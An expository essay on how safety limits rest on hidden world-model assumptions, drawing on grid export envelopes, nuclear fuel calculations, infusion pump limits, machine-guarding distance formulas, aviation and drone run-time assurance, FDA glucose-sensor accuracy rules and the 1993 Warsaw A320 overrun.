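Utilities can work out which phase each home is on from smart-meter data, because the voltages of homes on the same phase tend to rise and dip together. Solar panels disturb this pattern, but *A data-driven approach for topology correction in low voltage distribution networks* (2025) reports accuracy above 95 per cent once their effect is filtered out. At that accuracy, five homes on a network of 114 could still be assigned to the wrong phase.

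### Violations and lost exports

Ochoa and colleagues simulated a summer weekday on a network of that size, in which 35 homes already had ordinary solar panels. They added a 10-kilowatt solar and battery system to some of the other homes, set those homes' export limits by several methods, and assumed that each exported as much as its limit allowed. The table shows the share of all homes whose voltage complied with the Australian standard, which requires at least 95 per cent, and how much energy the limits let the homes with batteries export in a day.

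| How the utility sets the limit | Compliance, 15% of homes with envelopes | Compliance, 40% of homes with envelopes | Daily exports at 15% (MWh) | Daily exports at 40% (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.5 kilowatts | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Spare transformer capacity only | 96% | 57% | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Transformer capacity and estimated voltage at one home | 100% | 94% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| The same, allowing for voltage changes at the start of the cable | 96% | 87% | 3.8 | 5.0 |
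| Full network model | 100% | 100% | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The fixed limit kept every home in range, but at the times of day examined it allowed only about 15 to 50 per cent of the exports the network could have taken. The method based on transformer capacity needs just one measuring point, and it worked well enough when few homes had envelopes. When 40 per cent of homes had them, the voltage reached 265 volts, because the calculation did not include voltage.

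The two methods that estimate voltage at one home are supposed to use the worst-affected home, and the researchers chose the one furthest from the transformer. When a quarter of homes had envelopes, a different home was the worst affected. The more elaborate method then let the voltage reach 261 volts, higher than the 256 volts it reached when 40 per cent of homes had envelopes. An assumption that most engineers would probably have approved therefore failed for one arrangement of solar panels.

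The full model scored perfectly in a simulation that assumed the utility's model was perfect, so the calculated voltages could not differ from the "real" ones. The high-voltage line was a real one in Victoria, but the researchers had no models of the low-voltage streets it supplied, so they built plausible ones from the number of customers and the utility's design rules. The results show how much a utility loses by leaving things out of a correct model, but not how often real models are incorrect.

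A bad envelope often has mild consequences because solar inverters, which connect the panels to the supply, measure the voltage themselves. Australian standards require them to adjust their power as the voltage rises. Ochoa and colleagues credit the inverters in the ordinary solar homes with making the crudest method workable when few homes export, though this help runs out as more do.

### "Model-free" envelopes

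A utility without a network model can try to estimate a street's voltages from data. Bassi, Ochoa and colleagues (2023), in *Final Report*, trained a neural network on past smart-meter readings to predict each home's voltage from the power that all the homes use or export. The utility then tests different export levels much as before, but uses the neural network instead of the power-flow equations. In tests with data from more than 690 customers, the average error was below 1.5 volts in most cases.

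An average error of 1.5 volts is impressive for a method that needs no survey of the cables. In the earlier example, however, 1.5 volts corresponds to about 0.9 of the 5.1 kilowatts, and some errors will be larger.

A neural network that predicts voltage from power is a world model, so the developers' term "model-free" is misleading for these envelopes. The method replaces the assumption that the utility's cable records are right with the assumption that the street will keep behaving as it did in the data.

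Bassi and colleagues describe two ways the new assumption can fail. First, some customers' power hardly varies, so the neural network learns little about how they affect the voltage. When the calculation tests a large export for one of them, the predictions go wrong for every customer on the street. Their solution is to leave such customers out until better data arrive. Second, the neural network becomes outdated when the utility rewires the street or connects a new customer, so the utility must update it.

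Extrapolating beyond the data is hard to avoid completely, because an envelope is meant to show how much more homes could export than they normally do. An engineer who knows a cable's resistance can predict its effect at 10 kilowatts as easily as at 2, but a statistical fit to exports of around 2 kilowatts gives much less assurance about 10.

Antić and colleagues present their tenfold result as a warning about methods that rely on a correlation between voltage and power. Earlier versions of the model-free method did leave out the current limits of cables and transformers. The final version adds them by comparing the homes' total power with the equipment's ratings. The need for these limits was not evident from the data, so an engineer had to know about it.

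AusNet Services, a utility in Victoria, developed a more cautious statistical method. It sets limits by assuming voltages close to the highest recorded at each home over the previous four weeks. The University of Melbourne's *Testing Different DOE Approaches at DER Penetration levels in real-world networks* (2023) compared a stand-in for this method with envelopes from a verified network model. When the network had plenty of spare capacity, both gave the same limits. As more homes joined, the cautious method restricted them sooner than the verified model did, and at the busiest times it could allow nothing even when the verified model allowed full capacity. Customers therefore lose some capacity because the utility knows too little about its network, though they get some protection in return.

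### Nuclear technical specifications

The licence of a US nuclear plant includes *technical specifications*, the limits within which its operators must run it. *Safety limits* bound quantities such as coolant pressure to protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. If operators exceed one, they must shut the reactor down. *Limiting conditions for operation* specify which equipment must be working and how hard operators may run the reactor. If a plant does not meet one, its operators must take a specified action, usually within a set time, or shut the reactor down.

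One of these conditions limits the power from each length of fuel rod. Operators can check it with instruments while the reactor is running, but the requirement behind it is that the *cladding*, the metal tube around the fuel, must not get too hot if a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, limits the cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 1,200 degrees Celsius, according to a news release that beSpacific republished.

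Engineers can't break a pipe at a working plant to see how hot the cladding would get, so they calculate the temperature with computer programs and choose a power limit that keeps the cladding cool enough. Decades of normal operation provide almost no evidence about whether the calculation is right, because the accident never happens.

The calculation depends on the temperature of the fuel before the accident. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it is used, partly because radiation damages its structure and fission products build up inside it. A used pellet therefore runs hotter than a new one at the same power, and it holds more heat that must escape through the cladding when the coolant is lost. Several older programs left this effect out.

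NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a meeting between the regulator's staff and its advisers, explains how this happened. Engineers measure fuel use by *burnup*, the energy produced per tonne of fuel. When companies developed the older programs, they had temperature measurements only up to about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne, and the evidence for a fall in conductivity was inconclusive. The regulator later allowed plants to run fuel to a burnup of 62. From the 1990s, instruments inside fuel at the Halden research reactor in Norway showed that conductivity does fall.

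The error also survived because the programs agreed with other measurements. Engineers could puncture a used fuel rod and measure how much gas had escaped from the pellets, so they adjusted the programs to match. Hotter fuel releases more gas. Because the programs underestimated the fuel's temperature, engineers had to assume that gas moves through the fuel more easily than it does. This corrected the gas predictions but left the predicted temperatures too low. Sam Armijo, a member of the committee, said of this kind of adjustment that "little by little, you get to the things that are just guesses".

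By the time of the meeting, the NRC staff had received 50 to 60 reports, which estimated the error's effect at anywhere from nothing to 200 or 300 degrees. The NRC had issued a notice about the problem in October 2009. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants* reports that the reactor maker Westinghouse told the NRC about one plant's analysis in December 2011. The effect could raise the peak cladding temperature there by more than 100 degrees Fahrenheit in a worst-case loss of coolant. The NRC then asked 11 plants for their own analyses.

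Whether such an error matters depends on how close a plant was to the limit. Adding 100 degrees to a calculated peak of 1,900 would leave the cladding 200 degrees below the limit, but adding it to a peak of 2,150 would put the cladding over. At the meeting, a staff member said that a change of 20 degrees would not justify making a plant act early, but that 200 or more might. Staff also reported that some of the fuel makers' calculations were still conservative despite the error, while others needed a correction factor.

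Where the calculations remained cautious, the margin had absorbed an error nobody had planned for. This is the main advantage of a general margin over a list of specific allowances. According to an NRC paper (2013) on licensing high-burnup fuel, reviewers set fuel limits using "all known degradation mechanisms". They can hardly do more, but limits set this way don't protect against a mechanism for which the evidence is still unclear.

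According to the staff, the root cause was that plants had kept using the programs well beyond the data that supported them. Withdrawing a program was difficult because plants' technical specifications cited it. The regulator now requires the maker of one newer program to compare it with new data every five years. That requirement treats the model as something that can go out of date, as an estimate of a wearer's insulin sensitivity can.

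### Dose limits on hospital infusion pumps

A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Many pumps now contain a *drug library*, which lists the highest and lowest acceptable dose rates for each drug. A *soft* limit produces a warning that the nurse can override, and a *hard* limit blocks the dose. Hospital pharmacists and doctors usually set these limits using reference books and their own experience. The limits therefore depend on a clinical judgment about what any patient on a particular ward might need.

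In *Insights from the Sharp End of Intravenous Medication Errors*, Husch and colleagues (2005) compared 426 running infusions with doctors' orders. They found 389 errors and judged that the limits available on pumps at the time would have prevented only one. Wrong rates accounted for 37 of the errors, and programming mistakes caused three of those. Many of the others involved labels, missing orders or patient identification.

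Even when the error is in the rate, a limit like this catches only doses that would be wrong for almost every patient. Suppose the limit for a drug is 20 units an hour, a doctor orders 5 and the nurse enters 12. The pump accepts 12, more than twice what was ordered, because the limit allows for patients who need that much. A limit below 12 would catch the mistake but also block treatment that those patients need.

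Rothschild and colleagues (2005), in *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps*, switched the limits and warnings on and off in alternating periods for heart-surgery patients. The rate of serious medication errors was 2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days with them on and 2.03 with them off, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nurses bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of infusions while it was on. The result is therefore evidence against the limits as people used them, but weaker evidence about how well they could work if nobody bypassed them.

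*Errors and Discrepancies in the Administration of Intravenous Infusions* (Lyons and colleagues, 2018) reports on 2,008 infusions observed in 16 English hospital trusts. Of these, 11.5 per cent had errors, but only 1.1 per cent had an error that could have caused harm. The error rate was 10.3 per cent with a smart pump and 10.8 per cent without one, so the pumps made little measurable difference.

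Counts like these are a poor measure of protection against rare disasters. If a nurse enters ten times the intended dose once in every 10,000 infusions, a study of 2,008 infusions has about an 80 per cent chance of including no such case. A hard limit could stop nearly all of those overdoses and barely change the total number of errors. The studies show that most everyday errors happen within the limits, and that obeying a dose limit is far from enough to ensure that a patient gets the right treatment.

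Husch and colleagues recommended connecting pumps to electronic prescriptions, and some hospitals have done so. The pump can then compare the nurse's entry with the patient's own order, which would catch the 12 units in the example. But the check depends on the order being correct and belonging to the right patient.

### Safety margins

Defenders of command rules can answer many of these problems with a *safety margin*, the distance between the limit that people obey and the point at which harm is expected. If the margin is wide enough, the model behind the limit only needs to be roughly right. For example, the fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts kept the highest voltage at least 2 volts below the maximum in every scenario that Ochoa and colleagues simulated, even though it was applied without any information about conditions on the street at the time.

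Engineers can also calculate a margin from known uncertainties. Staff at the NRC meeting explained that the regulator's own fuel program can run the same case about 200 times while varying the fuel's dimensions, the power and the material properties. It then reports a value that should cover 95 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence. In one example, this raised the predicted gas pressure in a fuel rod from 1,600 pounds per square inch to 2,200 or 2,300. The added margin covers variation that engineers have identified and measured. If the equations omit a physical effect, all 200 runs omit it too, so a margin calculated this way would be large enough to cover the conductivity error only by chance.

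Margins also limit how much energy a system can deliver, and people tend to use them up. Utilities want dynamic envelopes because fixed limits waste solar power. With 15 per cent of homes under envelopes, the full network model allowed about six times the exports of the fixed limit. But the highest voltage rose to exactly 253 volts, so any error in the model could put a home out of range. Nuclear operators got more energy from their fuel by running it to higher burnup. Paul Clifford of the NRC told the meeting that it had been inadvisable to let plants use fuel more aggressively while they relied on the older programs.

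This partly settles whether a rule on commands avoids the need for a model. A limit set far from the point of harm is wasteful, but it can rest on a crude model that an engineer can check in an afternoon. As operators move the limit closer to that point, they depend increasingly on the model being accurate in detail, even though the rule looks just as simple.

Nobody knows how often unexamined limits are wrong. Researchers studied low-voltage networks because utilities already knew their records were poor, and the fuel error was found because one reactor had thermometers inside its fuel. A limit with no recorded problems may rest on a good model, have a margin that hides a bad one, or never have faced a severe test. To estimate the failure rate, somebody would have to recalculate a random sample of the limits in use from fresh data. A utility could check its export limits fairly cheaply by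 asking every home on a few randomly chosen streets to export its full allowance on a sunny day, then reading the meters. Fuel limits are much harder to check, because researchers have to reproduce parts of the accident in a laboratory and rely on a model to combine the results.

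## Who certifies that the limits are enough

Before a robot, an aircraft or an insulin pump goes into use, somebody has to accept responsibility for the claim that it is safe enough. This includes the claim that each of its limits is sufficient, even if nobody has written that down. The rules for machinery, aircraft and medical devices differ in where the claim appears, who signs for it, what evidence the signer needs and whether anybody checks it again once the product is in use.

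### How fast people move

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a dangerous machine. When someone breaks a beam, the controller commands the machine to stop. An engineer can prove that the controller always sends this command. But the machine takes time to stop and the person keeps moving, so the curtain protects them only if it is far enough from the moving parts.

The international standard ISO 13855 sets that distance. Its 2010 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reproduces, uses this formula:

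S = (K × T) + C

S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the danger. K is the speed at which people approach, T is the time from the moment the curtain reacts until the machine can no longer hurt anyone, and C is how far a hand can get through before the curtain reacts. According to the formula, a distance of S is enough to keep people from reaching the moving parts if the machine stops within T, nobody approaches faster than K, and nobody gets further than C undetected.

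Designers first use a K of 2,000 millimetres per second, the speed of a reaching hand. If this gives a distance above 500 millimetres, they may recalculate with 1,600, a walking speed, as long as the new distance is at least 500. Suppose the machine takes half a second to stop and the curtain reliably detects anything at least 30 millimetres wide. At walking speed, K × T is 800 millimetres. C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128, so the curtain must stand at least 928 millimetres away.

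Somebody approaching at 2,500 millimetres per second, a gentle jog, would need a K × T of 1,250 millimetres. With the curtain at 928 millimetres, they would reach the danger 0.32 seconds after detection, and the machine would keep running for another 0.18 seconds. The standard's scope excludes running, jumping and falling, so the claim does not cover a worker who jogs or trips towards the machine, even if the controller follows its rule exactly.

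The standard treats T much more strictly than K. Designers have to measure the stopping time and allow for measurement error. If the brakes can wear, designers should fit a device that monitors them or tell the owner what to check and how often. These checks matter because an increase in T from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds adds 160 millimetres to the required distance. The formula has no similar check on K, even though a factory can hire faster workers or let in visitors.

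#### Where the speed came from

American law uses a similar formula for stamping presses, which cut and shape sheet metal. The *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, multiplies the stopping time by 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. Garnett, Davis and colleagues, in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, trace this number to an experiment Löbl published in 1935. Löbl timed five men in 79 trials as they released a lever and reached for a plate in a mock press. The fastest reached 1.58 metres per second, which Löbl rounded up to 1.6 and took to be about as fast as a human hand could move.

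The original rule of 1971 was simpler. It kept workers' hands out of the press altogether, so it needed no assumption about hand speed. After the metalworking industry petitioned against it, OSHA revised the rule in 1973 to let workers load presses by hand. In 1974, to make the revised rule safer, OSHA added the distance formula, which relies on an assumed hand speed, K.

Garnett and colleagues tested the constant on 60 students aged 19 to 30, who pressed a pair of buttons and then reached for a target as fast as they could. With the buttons at waist height, 95 per cent of the students reached at less than 1.51 metres per second, so the constant protected nearly everyone. With the buttons at shoulder height, that speed rose to 2.825 metres per second, and the constant protected fewer than 10 per cent of them. For a press that closes in half a second, the legal distance is 0.8 metres, but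 protecting 95 per cent of these students would take 1.4 metres with the buttons at shoulder height.

The students were young and had practised, so most press operators are probably slower. But operators also reach fast in the accident the formula is meant to prevent, when they notice a misplaced part and grab for it after starting the press. The US institute for workplace safety research warned employers in 1987 that the constant did not protect every worker. The constant is still in OSHA's guide, and *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) reports that American standards bodies later adopted it for robots and other automated systems.

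The ISO walking speed has the same value, but Löbl measured hands, so the match does not show a common origin. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, reports that the ISO speeds for reaching and walking rest partly on old studies, mainly of workers who fed parts into machines such as presses. The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls the speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience". It also has an annex explaining its formulas and values, which should make the speeds easier to challenge.

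The German insurers' research institute has tested the speeds again. Twenty people each completed 40 cycles of assembly work beside a robot simulated in virtual reality, and the results supported both 1,600 and 2,000 millimetres per second. This is good evidence about ordinary work but little evidence about a worker who lunges, because the ISO speeds are for normal movements, not reflexes, and nobody in the experiment was in danger.

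#### What the new edition changed

The current edition replaces C with two terms, a reaching distance and a supplement for the limits of the equipment. DGUV gives the example of a camera system that watches the space around a robot, with a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, which makes K × T 480 millimetres. A system that can detect objects 55 millimetres wide typically detects an arm only from the elbow upwards, so the hand and forearm can pass through first. The designer therefore adds 388 millimetres for the reach of the hand and forearm, 50 for error in locating the person and 55 for the size of object the system can detect, which brings the total to 973. A system that detects only objects at least 70 millimetres wide can miss a whole outstretched arm, which raises the total to 1,450.

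This is a practical way to handle imperfect perception, because the engineer does not have to define what a person looks like in sensor data. A laboratory can measure the smallest object that the system reliably detects, and the formula converts the result into extra distance. Extra distance compensates for late detection but not for every perception error, such as mistaking a person for part of the machine.

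Testing also showed that an older limit was weak. The 2010 edition let designers leave a gap of up to 300 millimetres between the floor and the lowest beam. When the German researchers asked 43 school students aged at least 14 to crawl under an invisible detection zone, 41 got under at 300 millimetres and only one at 200. The current edition sets 200 millimetres as the normal maximum for equipment that only detects whole bodies, and allows 300 in industry only if a risk assessment shows that this gives enough protection.

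Designers must now also confirm that their machine fits the assumptions in the standard, which applies only to people aged 14 and over. In the European Union, the makers of most machines sign the declaration of conformity themselves. The same company therefore measures T, takes K from the standard and vouches for the result.

### Requirements and software in aviation

Aviation engineers divide this work between the system level and the software level. At the system level, SAE's ARP4754 guides the development of aircraft and their systems, and its companion ARP4761 describes methods for assessing their safety. The current versions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, date from 2023. Engineers at this level validate the requirements by showing that they are correct and complete for an aircraft in its real surroundings. Software engineers then use DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, to check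 whether the software meets the requirements passed down to it.

Jackson's example of an aircraft that overshot a wet runway shows why both levels matter. The software met its requirement, so even a perfect software review would have found nothing wrong. Only engineers validating the requirement had reason to question its assumption about the wheels.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the software side using the *Overarching Properties*, a proposed basis for future certification of civil aircraft in the United States. *Intent* means that the specification captures the requirements correctly and completely. *Correctness* means that the software implements the specification. *Innocuity* means that anything extra in the software, such as unused parts of a library, does no unacceptable harm. They add in a footnote that these properties concern software assurance, so safety validation is separate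 and comes first.

How hard it is to show intent for a command rule depends on the requirement the software team receives. If the requirement is "keep glucose above 70", the team must show that the dose limit achieves this, given the assumptions about the wearer, which is the sufficiency claim itself. If the requirement is "never exceed U units in four hours", intent is almost trivial to show, because someone settled the sufficiency claim at an earlier stage. A command rule therefore makes the software easier to certify partly by moving the hardest question to other people.

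This supports the sceptic's account of where the difficulty goes. Aviation is also supposed to work this way, since engineers who understand runways can judge assumptions about wheels better than programmers can. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, while hazard analysis "is not an exact science". An organisation that separates verification from hazard analysis at least knows which of its conclusions depend on judgement.

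#### Why testing cannot replace the argument

The manufacturer presents its evidence to an aviation authority, which decides whether to approve the aircraft. The target for failures that would prevent a safe landing is about one in a billion flying hours. Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets this target. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. A billion hours of testing would take one system about 115,000 years, and 1,000 copies running continuously would still need more than a century.

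They describe a way round this that starts from confidence in the design. If the engineering argument makes the authority 95 per cent confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more such hours. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 flying hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and ten copies of the system could complete them in six weeks. The record from that first year then supports a larger fleet in the second.

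This makes experience in service part of the safety argument, which is better than relying on a single approval. However, the 95 per cent comes from expert judgement, and it has to cover faults in the requirements as well as in the code. A fleet that has never landed on a flooded runway also provides no direct evidence about landing on one. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the calculation may not apply to systems with learned components, because nobody understands them well enough to supply the initial confidence.

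### What a guard needs to know

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers another route for such components. It covers *run-time assurance*, in which a guard supervises a function that has not gone through the usual aviation checks. That function can be a neural network, a cheap commercial autopilot or even a human. ASTM's first example is a system on American F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then gives it back.

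The guard has a *safety monitor*, a switch and at least one *recovery function*, which is a simpler controller that can keep the aircraft safe. The designer has to set two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safety, and the guard has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The monitor switches to the recovery function at the inner limit, which must leave the aircraft enough room to recover.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. It can descend at up to 10 metres per second, the guard takes half a second to react, and the recovery function slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second. At top speed, the drone descends 5 metres before the guard acts and another 10 while it levels out, so the inner limit has to be at 65 metres. If the measured height can be 3 metres too high, the limit has to be at 68.

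ASTM requires designers to work through delays like these, and an engineer can test the result in flight. It also requires them to choose outer limits that keep the aircraft safe, but it cannot establish that 50 metres is enough, because that depends on whether there is a 60-metre mast in the area. The claim that the limits are enough therefore depends entirely on this second requirement, and to meet it the designer needs to know where the drone will fly.

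The requirements for the guard's own inputs are more detailed. The monitor and the recovery function may use only *assured* data, meaning data backed by evidence. All other data first goes through an *input manager*, which rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It also compares independent measurements using known models of how they should behave together. If satellite positioning shows the drone dropping 20 metres in a second while the air pressure stays constant, one of the two measurements is wrong. The input manager must also report how accurate and recent each value is.

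These checks suit symbolic inputs. They are much less useful for a neural network that outputs "no pedestrian ahead", because that output is always within range and there may be no independent measurement to check it against. The checks also require a small world model, since somebody has to know how height and air pressure are related. Two sensors with the same fault can also agree and still be wrong.

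F3269 restricts where the guard can be relied on. ASTM defines its *coverage* as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

coverage = (all conditions the monitors handle) ∩ (all conditions the recovery functions handle)

If the monitors work at any height above 30 metres and the recovery function works in winds up to 12 metres per second, the drone may fly only above that height and in winds within that limit. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the US aviation regulator, Boeing and other organisations that worked on the revision, explains that designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid flying there. The guard also needs the same level of assurance that the function it supervises would have needed without it. Putting a guard around a neural network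 therefore doesn't reduce the rigour required, but applies it to something simple enough to examine.

ASTM advertises that a manufacturer can upgrade the supervised function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument relies on the guard. But a more capable controller may exploit a limit that is slightly too loose, so an approval that still applies after the upgrade should not rely on the old controller's good behaviour.

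ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions, and it offered the practice to help authorities accept them. The practice gives the designer and the authority a common list of things to prove, but they still have to judge whether the outer limits are safe.

### Accuracy rules for glucose sensors

American rules divide an automated insulin system into a glucose sensor, a controller that calculates doses and a pump that delivers them. Each has its own device class, so a patient can combine products from different companies. This division makes it necessary to state what the designers of each part may assume about the others.

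The sensor rule is unusually precise. In FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), the US regulator for medicines and medical devices requires a clinical study that compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, the study has to give 95 per cent confidence that the share of accurate readings exceeds these minimums:

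| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Close to the blood value | Not badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | 70% within 15 per cent | 99% within 40 per cent |
| Above 180 | 80% within 15 per cent | 99% within 40 per cent |
| Whole range | 87% within 20 per cent | No separate minimum |

The rule also limits the most dangerous errors. The study may contain no reading above 180 mg/dL when the blood value is below 70, and no reading below 70 when the blood value is above 180. No more than 1 per cent of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, or the reverse.

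We can use these numbers in the earlier calculation of a safe dose, which allowed for a reading 40 mg/dL too high. A reading of 180 that is 40 per cent too high means a true glucose of about 129, so the error is about 51. For a wearer with a sensitivity of 80, using 51 instead of 40 lowers the limit from 0.875 units to 0.73, before any allowance for exercise or earlier insulin. The designer no longer has to guess the error, and anyone who doubts the figure can look up the test behind it.

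But the rule limits only how often large errors occur, and a proof needs a limit on how large they can be. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If 1 per cent of them were wrong by more than 40 per cent, that would be nearly three a day, though some would be too low and so would not lead to an overdose. The rule bans readings above 180 when glucose is really below 70, but this ban applies only to the study. If 3,000 independent readings contain no such error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A controller should therefore not give a large dose on the basis of a single reading.

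FDA covers several other ways the assumption could fail. The study must represent the people who will use the sensor and show consistent accuracy for as long as they wear it. The manufacturer must provide similar data for children or justify leaving them out. It must test for interference from foods and medicines, show that ordinary users can operate the sensor safely, and prevent use past the sensor's stated life. It must also report accuracy separately for each place on the body where people may wear the sensor.

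The controller's maker still has to check which sensors its controller can use, because belonging to this class does not make a sensor suitable for every system. FDA lists the use of an inadequate sensor in an automated dosing system as a distinct risk, and it has a separate product code for sensors in the same class that are not intended for automated dosing.

So the rule turns a hidden assumption into a tested contract, but only for the sensor. In the four-variable model, the sensor, controller and pump correspond to IN, SOF and OUT, and each now has a manufacturer who is responsible for it. The remaining relation, NAT, describes how the wearer's body responds to insulin and has no manufacturer. The controller's maker has to supply evidence about typical wearers, and a doctor or patient enters settings for the individual. If somebody enters the wrong insulin sensitivity, the dose can be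 wrong even when the sensor meets every number in the table.

A named FDA official signed the order, which states that the requirements provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. FDA created the class at the request of Dexcom, whose G6 sensor was the first in it. Later manufacturers can seek clearance by showing that their sensors are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They must also have controls to ensure that each released product meets the specification. But the special requirements for this class do not include repeating the accuracy study on sensors in everyday use, so a problem that appears only after release has to be found in some other way, such as through complaints and injury reports.

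### Treatments that no simple limit can make safe

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argue that certification can rest on conventional risk controls around an AI system rather than on the AI itself. For example, a robot behind a light curtain may run on a neural network that nobody understands. If the curtain cuts the power in time to stop the robot before a person reaches it, the certifier needs to examine only the curtain, the brakes and the distance between the curtain and the robot. The quality of the network affects how well the robot works but has little effect on whether it injures someone who walks in.

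Their sepsis treatment example shows where this stops working. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors give fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise the pressure. Too little vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood, while too much can cut off blood to the fingers, toes or gut. An AI system that recommends doses could therefore do serious harm by recommending too much or too little.

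Suppose a hospital caps a vasopressor at 20 units an hour (the units are invented) and a patient is receiving 4. The AI could recommend 18 or zero without breaking the rule, and either might kill the patient. The hospital could prevent sudden jumps by adding a rule that the dose may change by no more than 3 units an hour. But if the patient's blood pressure collapsed and they needed 15, the rule would delay the full dose by more than three and a half hours. A looser rule would allow a faster response but also larger mistakes.

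The robot is safe for everybody when it stands still, and the guard can stop it in a fraction of a second. An insulin pump has a state that is safe for a few hours. Sepsis treatment may have no safe state, because every dose, including zero, is wrong for some patients. The right dose also changes with the patient's condition, so a guard that could reliably choose it would need nearly as much medical knowledge as the AI.

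The certifier therefore needs evidence about the AI's own recommendations. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) made safety part of the learning system's design, concentrating on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. A doctor can also check each recommendation, but this relies on judgement that a simple limit could not exercise, and the hospital has to show that tired doctors reviewing dozens of recommendations will notice the bad ones.

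### Unavoidable or accountable

The regimes can be compared by what happens to the claim after somebody writes it down.

| Regime | Where the claim appears | Who accepts it | What is checked in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | The distance formula and its listed assumptions | Usually the manufacturer | Stopping time, if it can get worse |
| Aircraft systems | Safety assessment and validated requirements | Aviation authority | Failures, which then inform confidence in the design |
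| Guards under F3269 | Outer limits and coverage | Designer, then the authority | The guard's inputs and the aircraft's behaviour, continuously |
| Glucose sensors | Accuracy requirements and clinical study | FDA | No repeat of the accuracy study under the sensor rule |

The sceptic can point out that every row depends on a number or an assumption that did not come from a proof. A committee chose 1,600 millimetres per second, a designer chooses how high a drone must fly, and the FDA decided that 99 per cent was enough. Certification adds signatures and procedures, but the judgements can still be wrong, as they were for the certified Boeing 737 MAX.

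The better argument for certification is that it lets other people find the mistakes. Garnett and colleagues could test the American hand speed because it was a published number with a known source. The German researchers could ask teenagers to crawl through a 300-millimetre gap because the standard gave the height. A limit an engineer chose privately and hid in a program would have been much harder to examine.

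The history of the hand speed also shows that making an assumption public achieves little by itself. American researchers warned in 1987 that the speed did not protect all workers, and OSHA still publishes it. Everyone can read the assumption and the evidence against it, but nobody has had to change it. The nuclear regulator's demand is stronger because it gives a particular company a deadline, requiring it to compare one fuel program with new data every five years.

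Regulators could ask for the same wherever a command limit depends on a fact about people. A standard could state who measured each number, on whom, and when it must be measured again. This would be easy for an approach speed, since researchers can time hundreds of workers with motion-capture equipment in a few weeks. It would be harder for insulin sensitivity, which varies between people and over time, so the check would have to continue as long as each person uses the pump.

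## What accident reports and fault surveys show

If nobody rechecks an assumption once a system is in service, an accident may be the first sign that it is false. Official investigators then compare what the designers believed with the evidence from recordings and wreckage. The accidents relevant to this dispute are those in which the controller followed its rule and people were still harmed.

In Jackson's entailment, W and S together guarantee R. If S held but R failed, then either W was false or the deduction was wrong. So even if investigators find a false assumption behind every such accident, we can't infer from this how often assumptions are false. The reports are more useful for learning which assumption failed, and whether anyone had written it down or had reason to doubt it.

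### Landing logic at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died, and the other 68 people on board survived.

An A320 slows down on a runway using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. *Spoilers* are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and *thrust reversers* redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can cause a crash if fully deployed in flight, so the software allowed them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers could deploy only if there was a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg, or if wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both legs carried that load. The brakes worked only if the wheels were turning at a set fraction of a reference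 speed. Jackson's wet runway example appears to be a simplified version of this accident, since the real reversers depended on weight and not on turning wheels.

Other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind near the runway, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their airline's manual allowed. The pilot also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left leg registered contact only nine seconds later, after another 755 metres. According to the University of Bielefeld, the extra speed kept the wings lifting, so the wheels carried little weight, and the flooded surface kept them from spinning up. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but the software could extend them only after the lift had fallen enough for both legs to take the load. By then the aircraft had 1,275 metres of runway left, and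 it went off the end at 72 knots (about 133 kilometres per hour).

The software followed its rule exactly. The rule guards against a fault of commission, deploying the devices in the air, but here it contributed to a fault of omission. The crew could not override it.

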